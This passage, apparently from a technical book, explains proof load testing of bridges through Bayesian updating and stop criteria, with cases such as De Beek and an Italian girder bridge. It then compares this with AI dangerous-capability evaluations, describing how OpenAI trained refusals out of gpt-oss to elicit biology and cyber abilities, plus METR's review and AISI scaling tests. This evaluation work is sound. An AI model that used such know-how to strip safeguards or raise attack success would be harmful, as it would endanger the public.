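| 1.2 | 16 per cent | 0.09 per cent | 3.12 |
| 1.3 | 25 per cent | 0.006 per cent | 3.86 |

The gain in the third column requires breaking some items in the test, as the second column shows. If an owner put 1,000 such items into service untested, about 57 would fail. A test at 1.2 would break about 159 of them, and fewer than one of the 841 left would fail later. But only about 56 of the 159 broken items would have failed in service. The other 103, though weak, would have survived their service loads. Losing them may be worthwhile for cheap components, but the owner of a single bridge has to weigh a 16 per cent chance of wrecking it in the test against a 5.7 per cent chance that it would have failed in service.

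### When a pass is most informative

Suppose the engineers had known the strength better, with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.3. The item's failure probability before the test is then 0.28 per cent. Only 2.3 per cent of such items would fail at 1.2, so a pass is likely and reduces the failure probability about fivefold, to about 0.05 per cent. The reduction was more than sixtyfold for the item whose strength was less certain. That item was about 20 times as likely to fail as this one before the test, but is less than twice as likely afterwards.

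The owner who can learn most from a test therefore also runs the greatest risk of breaking the item. A test helps little if the main uncertainty is about the load. An engineer who knows a sea wall's exact strength, but not how high the waves will be, learns nothing about the waves by load-testing the wall.

### Tests that miss defects

The cut-off is valid only if every item weaker than the test load fails the test. Real tests can miss weak items, for example because the load does not reach the faulty part. If 2 per cent of 10,000 items are defective and the test catches 95 per cent of those, it removes 190 defective items and passes the other 10 along with the 9,800 sound ones. About 1 survivor in 980 is then defective, compared with 1 item in 50 before the test.

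The 95 per cent is the share of defective items that the test catches, not the share of survivors that are sound. If 20 per cent of the original items had been defective, the same test would have left about 1 defective item in every 81 survivors. A maker who knows the catch rate cannot calculate how reliable the survivors are without also knowing what share of the items were defective before the test.

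Running the same test again might seem to remove 95 per cent of the remaining defects, leaving 1 in about 19,600. That is right only if each defective item had a fresh 95 per cent chance of being caught. If the ten survivors passed because their faults lie where the test puts no load, they will pass every time. (The same doubt applies to repeated attack attempts on an AI model.)

*Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (Bakeer and Jäger, 2025) treats quality control in construction as a filter of this kind and describes it with an operating characteristic curve, which gives the chance of acceptance at each level of quality. A perfect proof test rejects every structure weaker than the test load and passes every stronger one, so its curve is a single step. An imperfect test has a more gradual curve, and engineers multiply the old strength distribution by this curve instead of cutting the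 distribution off at the test load.

### Strength shown by years of service

The same arithmetic works for a load that nobody applied on purpose. Hall and Nowak (1984) took it up in *Reliability Verification Using Service Loads* because of the spot-welded steel supports that carried electrical cables in nuclear power stations. Prototypes of some designs had shown low strengths in the laboratory, yet the supports in the stations seemed to be doing their job.

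Hall and Nowak treated the weight the supports were already carrying as a proof load. Nobody had measured that weight exactly, so they gave it a distribution and multiplied the old curve for strength by the chance that the load had been lower than each strength:

new f(r) ∝ f(r) × (chance that the past load was below r)

They then tried the method on a general case with an average strength of 200 units, an average future load of 100, and a β of 2.0. They kept the total uncertainty the same but varied how much of it came from strength and how much from load. The last two columns of the table give the failure probability after the structure has carried a load of about 100 or about 150.

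| Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of future load | Before | After carrying 100 | After carrying 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2.3 per cent | 0.20 per cent | Below 0.00001 per cent |
| 49 | 10 | 2.3 per cent | 0.56 per cent | 0.00003 per cent |
| 40 | 30 | 2.3 per cent | 1.9 per cent | 0.44 per cent |
| 10 | 49 | 2.3 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

In the bottom row, the structure has carried 150 per cent of the average future load, but its failure probability has not visibly changed because the engineers already knew it was strong enough to carry that much.

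The failure probability of the cable supports fell from about 11 to 4 per cent for the weaker design and from 4 to 3 per cent for the stronger one. These reductions were modest because the supports had to be designed for earthquakes, and years of holding up cables are poor evidence of how they would perform in one. Hall and Nowak estimated that hanging another 1,100 pounds (500 kg) on each support of the weaker design would establish a β of about 3. By their strength figures, roughly one support in eight would break under the extra weight.

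Hall (1988), in *Reliability of Service-Proven Structures*, extended the argument to a structure's age. Each year of survival is a further test, so his estimates of reliability rise and the calculated failure rate falls as a structure gets older. He also found that a gross error in the structure's strength becomes less likely. If one structure in 1,000 contained a blunder that gave it a 10 per cent chance of collapse each year, only 12 per cent of these flawed structures would still be standing after 20 years. About 1 in 8,200 of all the surviving structures would then contain the blunder.

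That calculation assumes that the blunder matters every year. In a quiet region, a missing earthquake brace could cause no failure for decades, so the structure's age would not be evidence that the brace was there. Hall therefore treats the match between how a structure would fail in the test and how it would fail in service as separate information. The calculation also assumes that the structure does not weaken. According to *Role of load history in reliability-based decision analysis of aging bridges*, deterioration and heavier traffic may cancel the gain in reliability from an older bridge's survival.

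The old exemption for American gas pipelines relied on past service in this way, but operators did not have to say how uncertain the pipe's strength was.

### A slab bridge from 1960

De Vries modelled all these effects over a century for a hypothetical bridge, a concrete slab spanning 10 metres. The bridge is of a type common in the Netherlands and was built in 1960 to the standards of the time. Its drawings are assumed to be lost, so he estimated the reinforcement from the old design rules. He considered only bending at mid-span, under the lane that carries most of the lorries. A real assessment would also have to cover shear near the supports.

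The new slab could resist about 4,100 kilonewton-metres (kNm) of bending on average, of which its own weight and road surface used up 822 kNm. Based on axle loads that sensors in Dutch motorways recorded in 2015, the heaviest traffic in an average year produces 1,150 kNm, before an allowance of about 10 per cent for vehicles bouncing on the deck. In the model, traffic loads grow each year by 0.4 per cent of their 2015 level, and after about 20 years the slab begins to lose 0.25 per cent of its original strength a year.

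De Vries calculated reliability one year at a time, as the chance that the bridge fails in a given year if it has not failed before:

yearly failure probability = (Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁)/(1 − Fᵢ₋₁)

where Fᵢ is the chance that it has failed by the end of year i. He required a yearly β of at least 4, in line with Dutch practice for existing motorway bridges.

With constant traffic and no decay, the reliability index β rises slowly for the whole century, because each year of survival makes it less likely that the slab is weak. When he includes traffic growth and decay, β falls. He set the rates so that it drops below 4 around 2020.

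In 2020 a crew tests the bridge with a load that produces a moment of 1,800 kNm, about 1.4 times the expected traffic peak for that year. The reliability index β drops sharply for the year of the test because the bridge is far more likely to fail under the test load than under ordinary traffic. If the bridge holds, β jumps back above 4, then declines as the concrete weakens and lorries get heavier. By 2030 β has no margin left above the required level, and passing a second test at 2,000 kNm keeps it high enough until 2040.

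The owner could have applied 2,000 kNm at once in 2020 and skipped the second test. That would also have kept β above 4 until 2040, but with a higher chance of breaking the bridge in 2020. An advantage of waiting is that the owner may replace the bridge by 2030 for other reasons and never need the heavier test.

The 2020 test load was less than two-thirds of the traffic load that the model predicted the slab could carry. A test that mild can still help because the target is so strict. A yearly β of 4 allows a failure probability of only 1 in 32,000, and most of the remaining risk comes from the small chance that the slab is much weaker than expected, a possibility that passing the test removes.

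### What a pass shows about loads and calculations

The engineers had only estimates of the strength, the weight of the slab and the accuracy of their formulas, and a pass is evidence about all three.

Suppose a bridge's strength is either 3.4 or 4.0 and the load from its own weight is either 1.0 or 1.5, with all four combinations equally likely. A test adds a load of 2.2. The total load is then 3.2 if the bridge is light and 3.7 if it is heavy, so only a bridge that is both weak and heavy fails. If the bridge passes, the other three combinations are still equally likely, so the chance that it is weak falls from a half to a third, as does the chance that it is heavy.

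The test also links the estimates of the deck's weight and the bridge's strength. If drilling later shows that the deck is heavy, the engineers know that the bridge must be strong. Treating the two revised estimates as independent would allow for a weak bridge with a heavy deck, which the test has ruled out.

A computer can do the same with many more variables. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2023), in *Time-dependent reliability assessment of existing concrete bridges with varying knowledge levels*, generated 500 million imaginary bridges for one version of the slab case, each with randomly chosen strength and loads. They discarded every bridge that would have failed the test and counted how many of the rest would fail under traffic. Discarding a bridge removes its unfavorable combination of values, so nobody has to decide which curves to cut.

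For De Vries, the main lesson of the slab case is that surviving a load changes the estimate of anything that stays the same from year to year, such as the permanent weight, the rate of decay and the error in the strength formula. He treats the proof test as just another load, very large and very brief. Next year's heaviest lorry is independent of this year's, so passing the test gives no information about it. Surviving past traffic does, however, make it a little less likely that the engineers have consistently underestimated traffic.

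### How much the starting assumption matters

Every result so far depends on a curve that someone had to choose before the test. This kind of calculation is called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. Critics object that two engineers could choose different curves and reach different answers from the same test.

De Vries and colleagues tried several choices on the slab bridge, leaving out decay and traffic growth. They assumed that the engineers had no strength calculation and had to guess how much capacity the slab had to spare for traffic. In each case, the slab then passed a test at 1,800 kNm.

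| Assumed spare capacity before the test | β after a pass | Chance of failure in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on the average yearly traffic peak | 3.95 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Bell curve centred on 1.5 times that peak | 4.17 | 1 in 66,000 |
| Anything from zero to three times the peak, low values likelier | 4.14 | 1 in 58,000 |
| Anything from zero to three times the peak, all equally likely | 4.29 | 1 in 112,000 |
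| Just enough to hold the test load | 3.43 | 1 in 3,300 |

The first four rows differ only slightly in β, as De Vries and colleagues note, which is reassuring given how different the assumed curves are. Passing the test removes the low end of each curve, which engineers know least about, so the result depends mostly on how much probability lies just above the test load. But the failure probabilities still differ by a factor of more than four, and the target β of 4 falls within the range of the four results. An owner who chose the first curve would have to strengthen the bridge or test it again, while an owner who chose any of the next three could leave it alone.

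The last row does not depend on this choice, because it is calculated as if the slab could carry no more than the load it has just survived. Standard target loads for bridge tests are based on this assumption. It is safe but unrealistic, since the bridge is very unlikely to have been about to fail at exactly the load where the crew stopped.

The starting curve has a larger effect on the risk of the test. When De Vries repeated the calculation for the bridge's full history with a vague strength curve, the load needed in 2020 rose from 1,800 to 2,000 kNm, and the load needed in 2030 rose from 2,000 to 2,100 kNm. The calculated chance of failing the first test was about 38 per cent. This figure reflects how little reason engineers with so little information would have to expect the bridge to hold, not the share of such bridges that are ready to collapse. De Vries concludes that they should gather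 more information before they test. Drawings, measurements of the reinforcement and concrete samples all narrow the curve without any risk of breaking the bridge.

In the 2023 version of the vague case, the missing knowledge kept β down to about 2.5 just before the first test, even after sixty years of traffic. That is a failure probability of about 1 in 160 a year. Ignoring all traffic before 2015 gave similar results, presumably because the older lorries were lighter, so a slab that had carried the recent ones would have carried them too.

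The shape of the curve can matter more than its width. *Reliability-Based Design of Proof Load Test Programs for Foundations* (Abdallah, Najjar and Saad, 2015) discusses foundation piles, where engineers test a few piles to draw conclusions about the rest of the site. Most earlier studies used the tests only to revise the piles' average strength. Because a pile is expected to survive a load below its predicted strength, such a result barely changes the estimated average, so one of those studies recommended test loads of more than 1.5 times the predicted strength.

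Other researchers assumed that soil conditions set a minimum below which no pile's strength can fall, and used the tests to revise that minimum. In their example, 30 piles out of 1,000 survived a load of just 0.6 times their predicted strength. This cut the required safety factor by 30 per cent with no loss of reliability. Abdallah and colleagues support the assumption of a minimum with physical models and databases of pile tests, which suggest it typically lies between 0.4 and 0.9 times the average strength. Without that support, most of the benefit would come from the assumption and very little from the 30 tests.

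### Errors in the load and damage from the test

The cut-off also moves if the crew applies a different load from the one it intended, and some weak items pass because they were loaded too lightly. In the first example, with a test at 1.2, the failure probability after a pass is 0.09 per cent if the test load is known exactly. It rises to 0.18 per cent if the actual load is uncertain with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and to 0.45 per cent if the standard deviation is 10 per cent.

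Some errors do less harm because they affect both the test and the traffic. Engineers usually calculate the bending in a bridge from the weight and position of the vehicles rather than measuring it directly. If their model underestimates the effect of every vehicle by 10 per cent, the real bending is higher than they think both under traffic and in the test. De Vries and colleagues assumed that the two errors were identical, in which case they cancel out, but acknowledge that using similar methods for both does not guarantee this. A wrongly weighed ballast block, for example, affects only the test.

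Damage from the test is harder to allow for. The formula applies only if the test leaves the item's strength unchanged. If the test at 1.2 reduced every survivor's strength by 5 per cent, the failure probability after a pass would be 0.42 per cent instead of 0.09 per cent. A 10 per cent loss would raise it to 1.5 per cent, and with a loss of about a sixth, survivors would be as likely to fail as untested items.

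Assuming an equal loss for every item is also too optimistic, because an overload does the most harm to the items that came closest to failing, and these account for nearly all the risk that remains after a pass. De Vries's model of the slab has no term for damage from the test, so the rise in β after 2020 and 2030 is real only if the crew can tell when the concrete is starting to be damaged and stop in time.

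## Planning and stopping a load test on an existing bridge

Before the first load goes on, the crew has to know which readings would be alarming so that it can stop in time. The owner also has to decide whether to test at all. About 60 per cent of Dutch bridges and viaducts date from before 1975, according to de Vries, and nobody could afford to load-test them all.

Engineers usually load-test an existing bridge because its drawings are lost or its decay can't be modelled. They may also test a bridge that seems sound but fails a strength calculation. Addonizio, Losanno and colleagues (2025), in *Value of proof load testing for prestressed concrete I-girder bridges*, describe a 1960s Italian highway bridge that, by the usual European check, had only 79 per cent of the required shear strength. Inspectors had found no distress at the ends of its girders, where shear is greatest, so the formula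 was probably too cautious. For girders that already pass the check, they calculate that a test adds less than 0.5 to the reliability index β, which hardly justifies closing a road.

A load on the deck also does not test for some problems, such as a river washing away the foundations, and the owner has to investigate those separately. Under Italian guidelines from 2020, a load test can justify keeping a bridge open temporarily, but engineers must complete the safety calculations within 60 days.

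### Choosing where to load

The Dutch have run several pilot tests, including one on the Vlijmen-Oost viaduct in 2013 with a special loading vehicle and one on the Vechtbrug in 2016 with a loading frame. In November 2015 a crew tested De Beek, a four-span concrete slab viaduct built in 1963 that carries a minor road over the A67 motorway. Inspectors had found cracks in the underside of the slab that year, and engineers had calculated that it was too weak in bending. Frangopol, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *Reliability-Based Analysis and Life-Cycle Management of Load Tests* that the viaduct was reduced from two lanes to one.

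Engineers find the critical position by calculating how the bending at each point of a span changes as an axle rolls across it, then adding the effect of the slab's own weight. In De Beek's first span, 10.8 metres long, the worst point was about 4.5 metres from the end. The crew placed two heavy axle loads 1.2 metres apart, one on each side of that point, and towards one edge of the deck, where the slab would strain most. They removed the concrete cover in several places to fix strain gauges to the reinforcing bars.

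### The factor of 1.4 and other target loads

In the United States, the *Manual for Bridge Evaluation* sets the default target load at 1.4 times the standard lorry load that engineers use to rate bridges. If the rating lorry produces a bending moment of 1,000 kilonewton-metres in a span, the test has to produce 1,400, plus an allowance for bouncing traffic. Engineers can adjust the multiple, for instance raising it if the failure of one member would bring down the span and lowering it if few lorries use the bridge. Addonizio and colleagues give the resulting range as 1.3 to 2.2.

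The default factor comes from a simple probabilistic analysis made in 1993. De Vries has redone it with modern traffic records, on the cautious assumption that the bridge can carry no more than the test load. His results show that the factor needed depends on the vehicle it multiplies. The heaviest axles of the American rating vehicle weigh 145 kilonewtons (kN), so a test at 1.4 applies 203 kN per axle. The European design vehicle has 300 kN axles even without a factor. An engineer who starts from the American vehicle therefore needs a much larger factor to reach the same reliability under Dutch traffic.

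European engineers often use the full design load, including its safety factors, as the target load. Frangopol and colleagues point out that this tacitly assumes a bridge that passes is as reliable as the design rules require. De Vries objects that design loads allow for an unusually weak structure meeting an unusually heavy load, whereas the strength of a bridge under test is already fixed. Design rules also require more reliability than an old bridge needs, because extra strength is cheap to add before construction.

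Two guidelines for concrete structures, written mainly for buildings, give more detail on how to run a test. The German guideline, revised in 2020, defines the target load in the same way as a European design load and lists several stop criteria, which are measured signs of distress at which a crew should halt the test. The American Concrete Institute's standard, ACI 437.2M, sets out loading sequences and the conditions for passing, and its latest edition also covers shear. The Netherlands has no standard procedure of its own for judging a bridge by a proof test.

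### Loading in steps and reading the signs

The crew at De Beek loaded the span in five cycles, to 600, 1,000, 1,400, 1,700 and 1,750 kN. The first load is the weight of the European design vehicle's two axles. The last, about 178 tonnes, is the design load with its safety factors included.

Dutch engineers found it useful to unload between steps, because deflection under load does not show whether a slab is bending elastically or has started to give way. If a span sags 10 mm under load and then returns to within 0.5 mm of its original level, it has behaved almost elastically. If 3 mm of the sag remains, something has yielded, slipped or cracked, and the crew should not add more load until they know what.

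Strain gives an earlier warning. Steel in De Beek's slab yields at a strain of about 1,400 millionths. At the highest load, the test had added 830 millionths, which brought the total, including strain from the slab's own weight, to roughly three-quarters of yield. Strain also rose faster as the load increased, from 44 millionths per extra 100 kN between the first two cycles to 80 between the last two. A crew that plots these readings during a test can see the slab losing stiffness well before the steel yields.

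Fitting gauges to the steel requires breaking open the concrete, so engineers have proposed limits for bending based on strain at the concrete surface, which is easier to measure but less accurate. Crack width is a third sign. A crack that stays open after unloading suggests that the bars crossing it have stretched permanently.

If a reading reaches its limit below the target load, the test has still produced a result. Frangopol and colleagues take the load at that point, s, as the strength of the bridge. The probability of failure afterwards is then the chance that traffic exceeds it:

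Pf = 1 − F(s)

where F(s) is the chance that the traffic load stays below s. The calculated reliability may well be lower than before the test, and the owner may have to restrict traffic. This is pessimistic, because a slab whose steel is about to yield can usually carry more before it collapses, but after such a reading it would be hard to defend anything more generous.

### Why shear is harder

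A concrete slab failing in bending usually sags and cracks visibly while its steel stretches. In shear, a diagonal crack can run through the concrete near a support with little warning, especially in older slabs with no steel to hold the crack together. Engineers find many ordinary Dutch slab bridges critical in shear when they assess them, and researchers are still working on stop criteria for these bridges.

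Laboratory tests on five concrete beams, each representing a strip of such a slab, show the difficulty. The tests come from a study by de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues in *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing* (2025). The researchers tracked cracks with cameras and gave more weight to those near the supports. Under the same load, the largest weighted crack width ranged from 0.05 mm in one beam to 0.26 mm in another. A limit of 0.1 mm would have halted three of the five tests at that load, although the researchers estimated that such beams could carry about 1.8 times as much on average. A higher limit would allow more load but leave less warning. Camera readings below about 0.08 mm may have been mostly noise.

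Engineers set cautious limits for stopping a load test because stopping too late can destroy the bridge, even though stopping too early wastes money. De Vries notes that nobody has established how cautious these limits need to be.

### Using the measurements after each step

The 2025 method replaces a fixed limit with a calculation that the engineers repeat after every increase in load. Before the test, they use laboratory specimens or a computer model to work out how a reading, such as crack width or strain, relates to the resistance ratio:

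X = strength ÷ load effect at that moment

A small reading points to a high ratio, and at failure X is 1. After each step, the engineers look up the average and spread of X for the new reading and multiply by the load effect the bridge has just carried to get a new estimate of its strength. They then remove the possibilities that survival has ruled out, as in the cut-off calculation, and work out β for ordinary traffic. They stop if β has reached the target; otherwise, they estimate the risk of the next step and decide whether to take it.

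The first of two case studies assesses an imaginary slab bridge with a 9-metre span in shear, using data from the five laboratory beams. If survival were the only evidence, the test load would have to be 1.59 times the characteristic traffic load, which traffic should exceed about once in 1,000 years. If crack widths are included, 1.26 times is enough for a yearly β of 4, about 20 per cent less. Because the bridge is imaginary, de Vries and colleagues took its crack widths from the same beams.

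The second case is De Beek, which was assessed in bending. The researchers had strain readings but no comparable laboratory slabs, so they used a computer model. They counted yielding of the steel as failure, which occurs well before collapse.

| Load on De Beek | Strain added in the steel (millionths) | Calculated chance of yielding at that load | β after the step, survival only | β after the step, with strain readings |
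|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 kN | 165 | Below 0.001 per cent | −1.70 | 3.58 |
| 1,000 kN | 340 | 0.07 per cent | 1.95 | 3.99 |
| 1,400 kN | 570 | 3.7 per cent | 4.12 | 5.00 |
| 1,700 kN | 790 | 18 per cent | 5.27 | 5.78 |
| 1,750 kN | 830 | 21 per cent | 5.40 | 5.92 |

(A negative β means that a year's traffic would more likely than not exceed the test load.)

The crew could have stopped at about 1,000 kN with the strain readings, but would have had to go to nearly 1,400 kN without them. De Vries and colleagues put the reduction at about 25 per cent. By either calculation, the last two cycles were unnecessary for a β of 4, and they carried by far the greatest risk of yielding.

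However, the saving at De Beek benefits from hindsight, because the researchers tuned their model to strains from the test, including those at high loads. A crew that stopped at 1,000 kN would not have had the later readings and would have known less about how the slab softens. A fair trial would fix the model first and then use it on a bridge that nobody had yet load-tested.

The method also depends on how closely the laboratory specimens resemble the bridge. In an earlier version, *Structural reliability updating using monitoring data from in-situ load testing* (2024), de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues assumed an uncertainty of only 2 per cent for this resemblance. In 2025 they raised it to 15 per cent, which is much easier to believe. In the earlier paper they also tested the effect of crack-width readings ten times as large as expected, and β fell by only 0.5 to 1. That is reassuring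 if the extra width is a measuring error, but if the cracks really are that wide, most engineers would want to stop and find out why, whatever the calculated β.

### Testing one span for many

The test at De Beek confirmed that the first span could carry two lanes. The second span, which crossed the motorway, was longer, at 15.4 metres. Engineers judged it strong enough only if they allowed the slab to yield in places and shift load elsewhere, which usually causes unwanted cracks. The viaduct stayed at one lane. The first span's result did not apply to the second because the two differed in length and spare strength.

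When spans are alike, a test on one gives evidence about the others. Spans built together share a contractor, a design and often the same batches of steel and concrete, so if one tests strong, the shared causes of weakness become less likely in all of them. But each span also has its own random variation, and the test provides no information about this variation in the spans the crew did not load.

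De Vries models these two sources of uncertainty separately, giving the whole family of spans an unknown average strength and letting the strength of individual sections vary around it. To estimate this variation in shear, he collected series of laboratory tests in which researchers had broken nearly identical beams. Within a series, strengths typically varied by 3 to 12 per cent, and he adopted 10 per cent. He then calculated how much heavier the test load must be when a test covers only some of the sections. The table is for bridges made of separate 10-metre slabs.

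| Sections tested, out of ten | Load multiplier for bending | Load multiplier for shear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Shear needs a larger increase because it varies more from place to place. Each slab has two critical sections for shear, one near each support, so the ten sections in the last column belong to only five spans. An owner who tests one end of one span would have to apply 76 per cent more load than the section itself requires, and might break an adequate span. Testing several sections at a lower load is often better.

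The multipliers are close to those in the German guideline, although de Vries derived them differently. His would be higher if he had not also counted every span's survival of a year of ordinary traffic. He warns that if the spans differ too much, no multiplier is large enough, and engineers have to sort them into smaller groups.

A moving load avoids some of the problem, since it tests every position it passes. For a continuous bridge of two 10-metre spans, de Vries found that a tipper truck would have to weigh 167 tonnes to bring every section he checked to a β of at least 4. That is far too heavy for the public road, so the crew would have to load the truck at the bridge. The bridge as a whole would still reach a β of only 3.6, because any of its many sections could fail.

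### The Italian girders

The Italian highway bridge has 21 spans of 42 metres and 126 prestressed girders, which are concrete beams held in compression by stretched steel cables. Engineers tested a deck with eight lorries of 42 tonnes each, driven on two at a time, while traffic used the parallel deck. After each pair drove on, they waited ten minutes and read the deflections at 11 points. The lorries reproduced the full European design load without extra safety factors, so the load factor was 1.0. The deck deflected in proportion to the load and recovered completely.

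Addonizio and colleagues' figures show that the owner avoided expensive strengthening of all 126 girders mainly because a fuller probability calculation replaced the cautious formula, although the paper credits the test. For shear, β over 50 years was already about 3.5 before the test, above the 2.8 required for an important existing bridge, and the test raised it to about 3.6. The test helped by confirming that the deck behaved as the engineers had assumed.

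Extending the result from one deck to 126 girders is less secure. Addonizio and colleagues assume that material strengths do not vary from place to place, which makes every girder as good as the one tested. De Vries's multipliers are for slabs under Dutch traffic and do not apply directly to these girders. Still, he would require 83 per cent more load where one shear section represents 20, and the Italian engineers added none. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the calculation and on inspections that found the other girders in similar condition.

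### A load that may break the bridge

A load heavy enough to prove a bridge safe may also break it. For the weakest girders that Addonizio and colleagues considered, a heavy test could raise β by as much as 2, but only with a high risk of failure during the test. If the owner limits that risk to 1 per cent, the possible gain falls to about 1 in bending and 0.5 in shear.

They suggest that loading in many small steps reduces the danger. For the Italian girders, they calculated a 60 per cent chance of cracking if nobody used the results of earlier steps, and about 10 per cent with 1,000 steps. But the lower figure is only the chance of cracking at the last step, given that the girder survived the one before. A weak girder will still crack during loading, however small the steps are. Small steps protect the bridge only if the readings between them warn the crew before the girder cracks, and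 in shear they may not.

A risk of 1 per cent would be intolerable for a bridge in traffic, but during a test the crew can close the deck and clear the area underneath, so the remaining risk is mostly financial. De Vries and colleagues know of no standard that sets a minimum reliability for the test itself, so owners have to compare the cost of a broken span with the cost of strengthening or replacing the bridge without a test. An owner can reasonably accept a fairly high risk if the alternative is demolition, but a heavy test is much harder to justify when a weight limit on a quiet road would do instead.

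The owner can also stop the test at a moderate load, below the full target, and restrict traffic to what that load can justify. This may be prudent for a slab that is critical in shear when no comparable slabs have been tested in a laboratory.

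## Testing what an AI model can do with more effort than users will spend

The load in a bridge test can be stated in kilonewtons, but when developers test an AI model for dangerous abilities, the load is the effort testers put in. Testers set the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and then try to improve the result as much as they can, for example by giving the model software tools, more time or extra training. Researchers call this elicitation. The model fails if it reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add protections. It passes if it stays below the threshold even though the testers tried harder than the developer expects users to.

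The symbols are the same as for the pressure vessel, but S is now the greatest effort the developer expects from any user, P is the effort in the test, and R is the effort at which the model would reach the threshold. The proof ratio is still P/S. A high R is still good, but here it means that dangerous ability is hard to elicit from the model. Testers work on a copy, so they can retrain it heavily without damaging the model that goes into use.

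### Five forms of effort

Testers can add effort in several ways.

- Training: they train the model further in the dangerous field, or train it to stop refusing requests.
- Tools: they connect the model to a web browser, a command line or specialist software.
- Agent software: they write the program that runs the model step by step, keeps its notes and divides up the work.
- Computing time: they let the model work longer on each task. The usual measure is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
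- Repeated attempts: they run the same task many times and count the best result, or the most common answer.

No single unit measures all five. If testers use a hundred times as many tokens as users will but do no extra training, the proof ratio is 100 for computing time and zero for training. Their result does not show what a user could do by retraining the model, just as Hutchinson's locomotives did not test the Tay Bridge against wind.

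Effort is also harder to apply than force. A jack applies the force its gauge shows, but testers can use a large budget badly, and a more skilful user might then get better results from the model with a smaller one. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it.

How much effort to expect from users depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of a model that runs on the developer's own computers can do only what the service allows. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with enough computing power can retrain it.

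### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to allow for this in 2025, before it published the weights of a model called gpt-oss. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but an attacker with the weights could train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed the refusals itself and then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

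OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the means to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It also assumed that the adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI then acted as this adversary, using its own most effective training methods.

The test was a large overload compared with anything an ordinary user would do, but the proof ratio for the assumed adversary was only about 1, or slightly more if OpenAI's methods were better than the adversary's would be.

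OpenAI judged the results largely by comparison with o3, an earlier model it had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 even after the extra training, it should also be below High.

In biology, the extra training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model then scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below o3 on the others. Its average on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, was similar to o3's. It did better than human experts on long written questions but worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

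In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and the model still performed worse than o3. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often by only a small margin. On SecureBio's tests with a web browser, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, and a smaller lead supports the decision to release it. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. They therefore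 want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### More attempts at the same question

OpenAI added computing time on one set of multiple-choice biology questions by running the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. The score stayed flat as the number of runs increased. Wallace and colleagues conclude that this is not an effective way to get more from the model.

The flat curve is weak evidence that the model had reached its limit, because a majority vote discards correct answers that are in the minority. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question in 30 per cent of runs and the same wrong answer in 50 per cent. More runs make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, but the chance that at least one of ten independent runs gives the right answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. A user who could recognise the right answer would therefore gain a great deal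 from repetition, though in biology recognising it may require a laboratory.

In cybersecurity, a correct answer is often easy to recognise because the attack works. OpenAI tested a model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Success on the professional-level challenges rose with the number of attempts, and OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker looking for weaknesses in a private copy of the software might make that many attempts, but on a live system hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

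OpenAI did not take the other forms of effort to their limit either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their agent software basic, and that an adversary might benefit from adding back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The "worst case" in their title is therefore an estimate, and a better-equipped adversary might get more out of the model.

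### METR's review and the missing pass mark

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes its own version.

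METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but the totals in METR's own summary add up to eight. Several of the changes improved the test. For example, OpenAI added training exercises on faulty laboratory procedures and reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find such faults.

METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations. The exception was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" in which it also considers safeguards and how people might misuse the model. When METR followed up, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them.

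This gap matters because o3 was close to the threshold. It had beaten the human expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Readers cannot tell whether a few more points on ProtocolQA would have changed the classification.

OpenAI has some reason to rely on judgement, since each test only approximates part of a real attack. Setting thresholds in advance may also stop its staff from moving the pass mark after they see a result. But outsiders have to take this on trust, because OpenAI described its tests and results well but did not publish the thresholds. A crane examiner can show the owner the maker's deflection limit before the lift.

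### How performance rises with computing time

Computing time is the easiest form of effort to measure, because testers can count tokens and see how the score changes as the model uses more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of this work on cyber attacks.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests AISI had run alongside the company Irregular. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that those tasks were beyond the models. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

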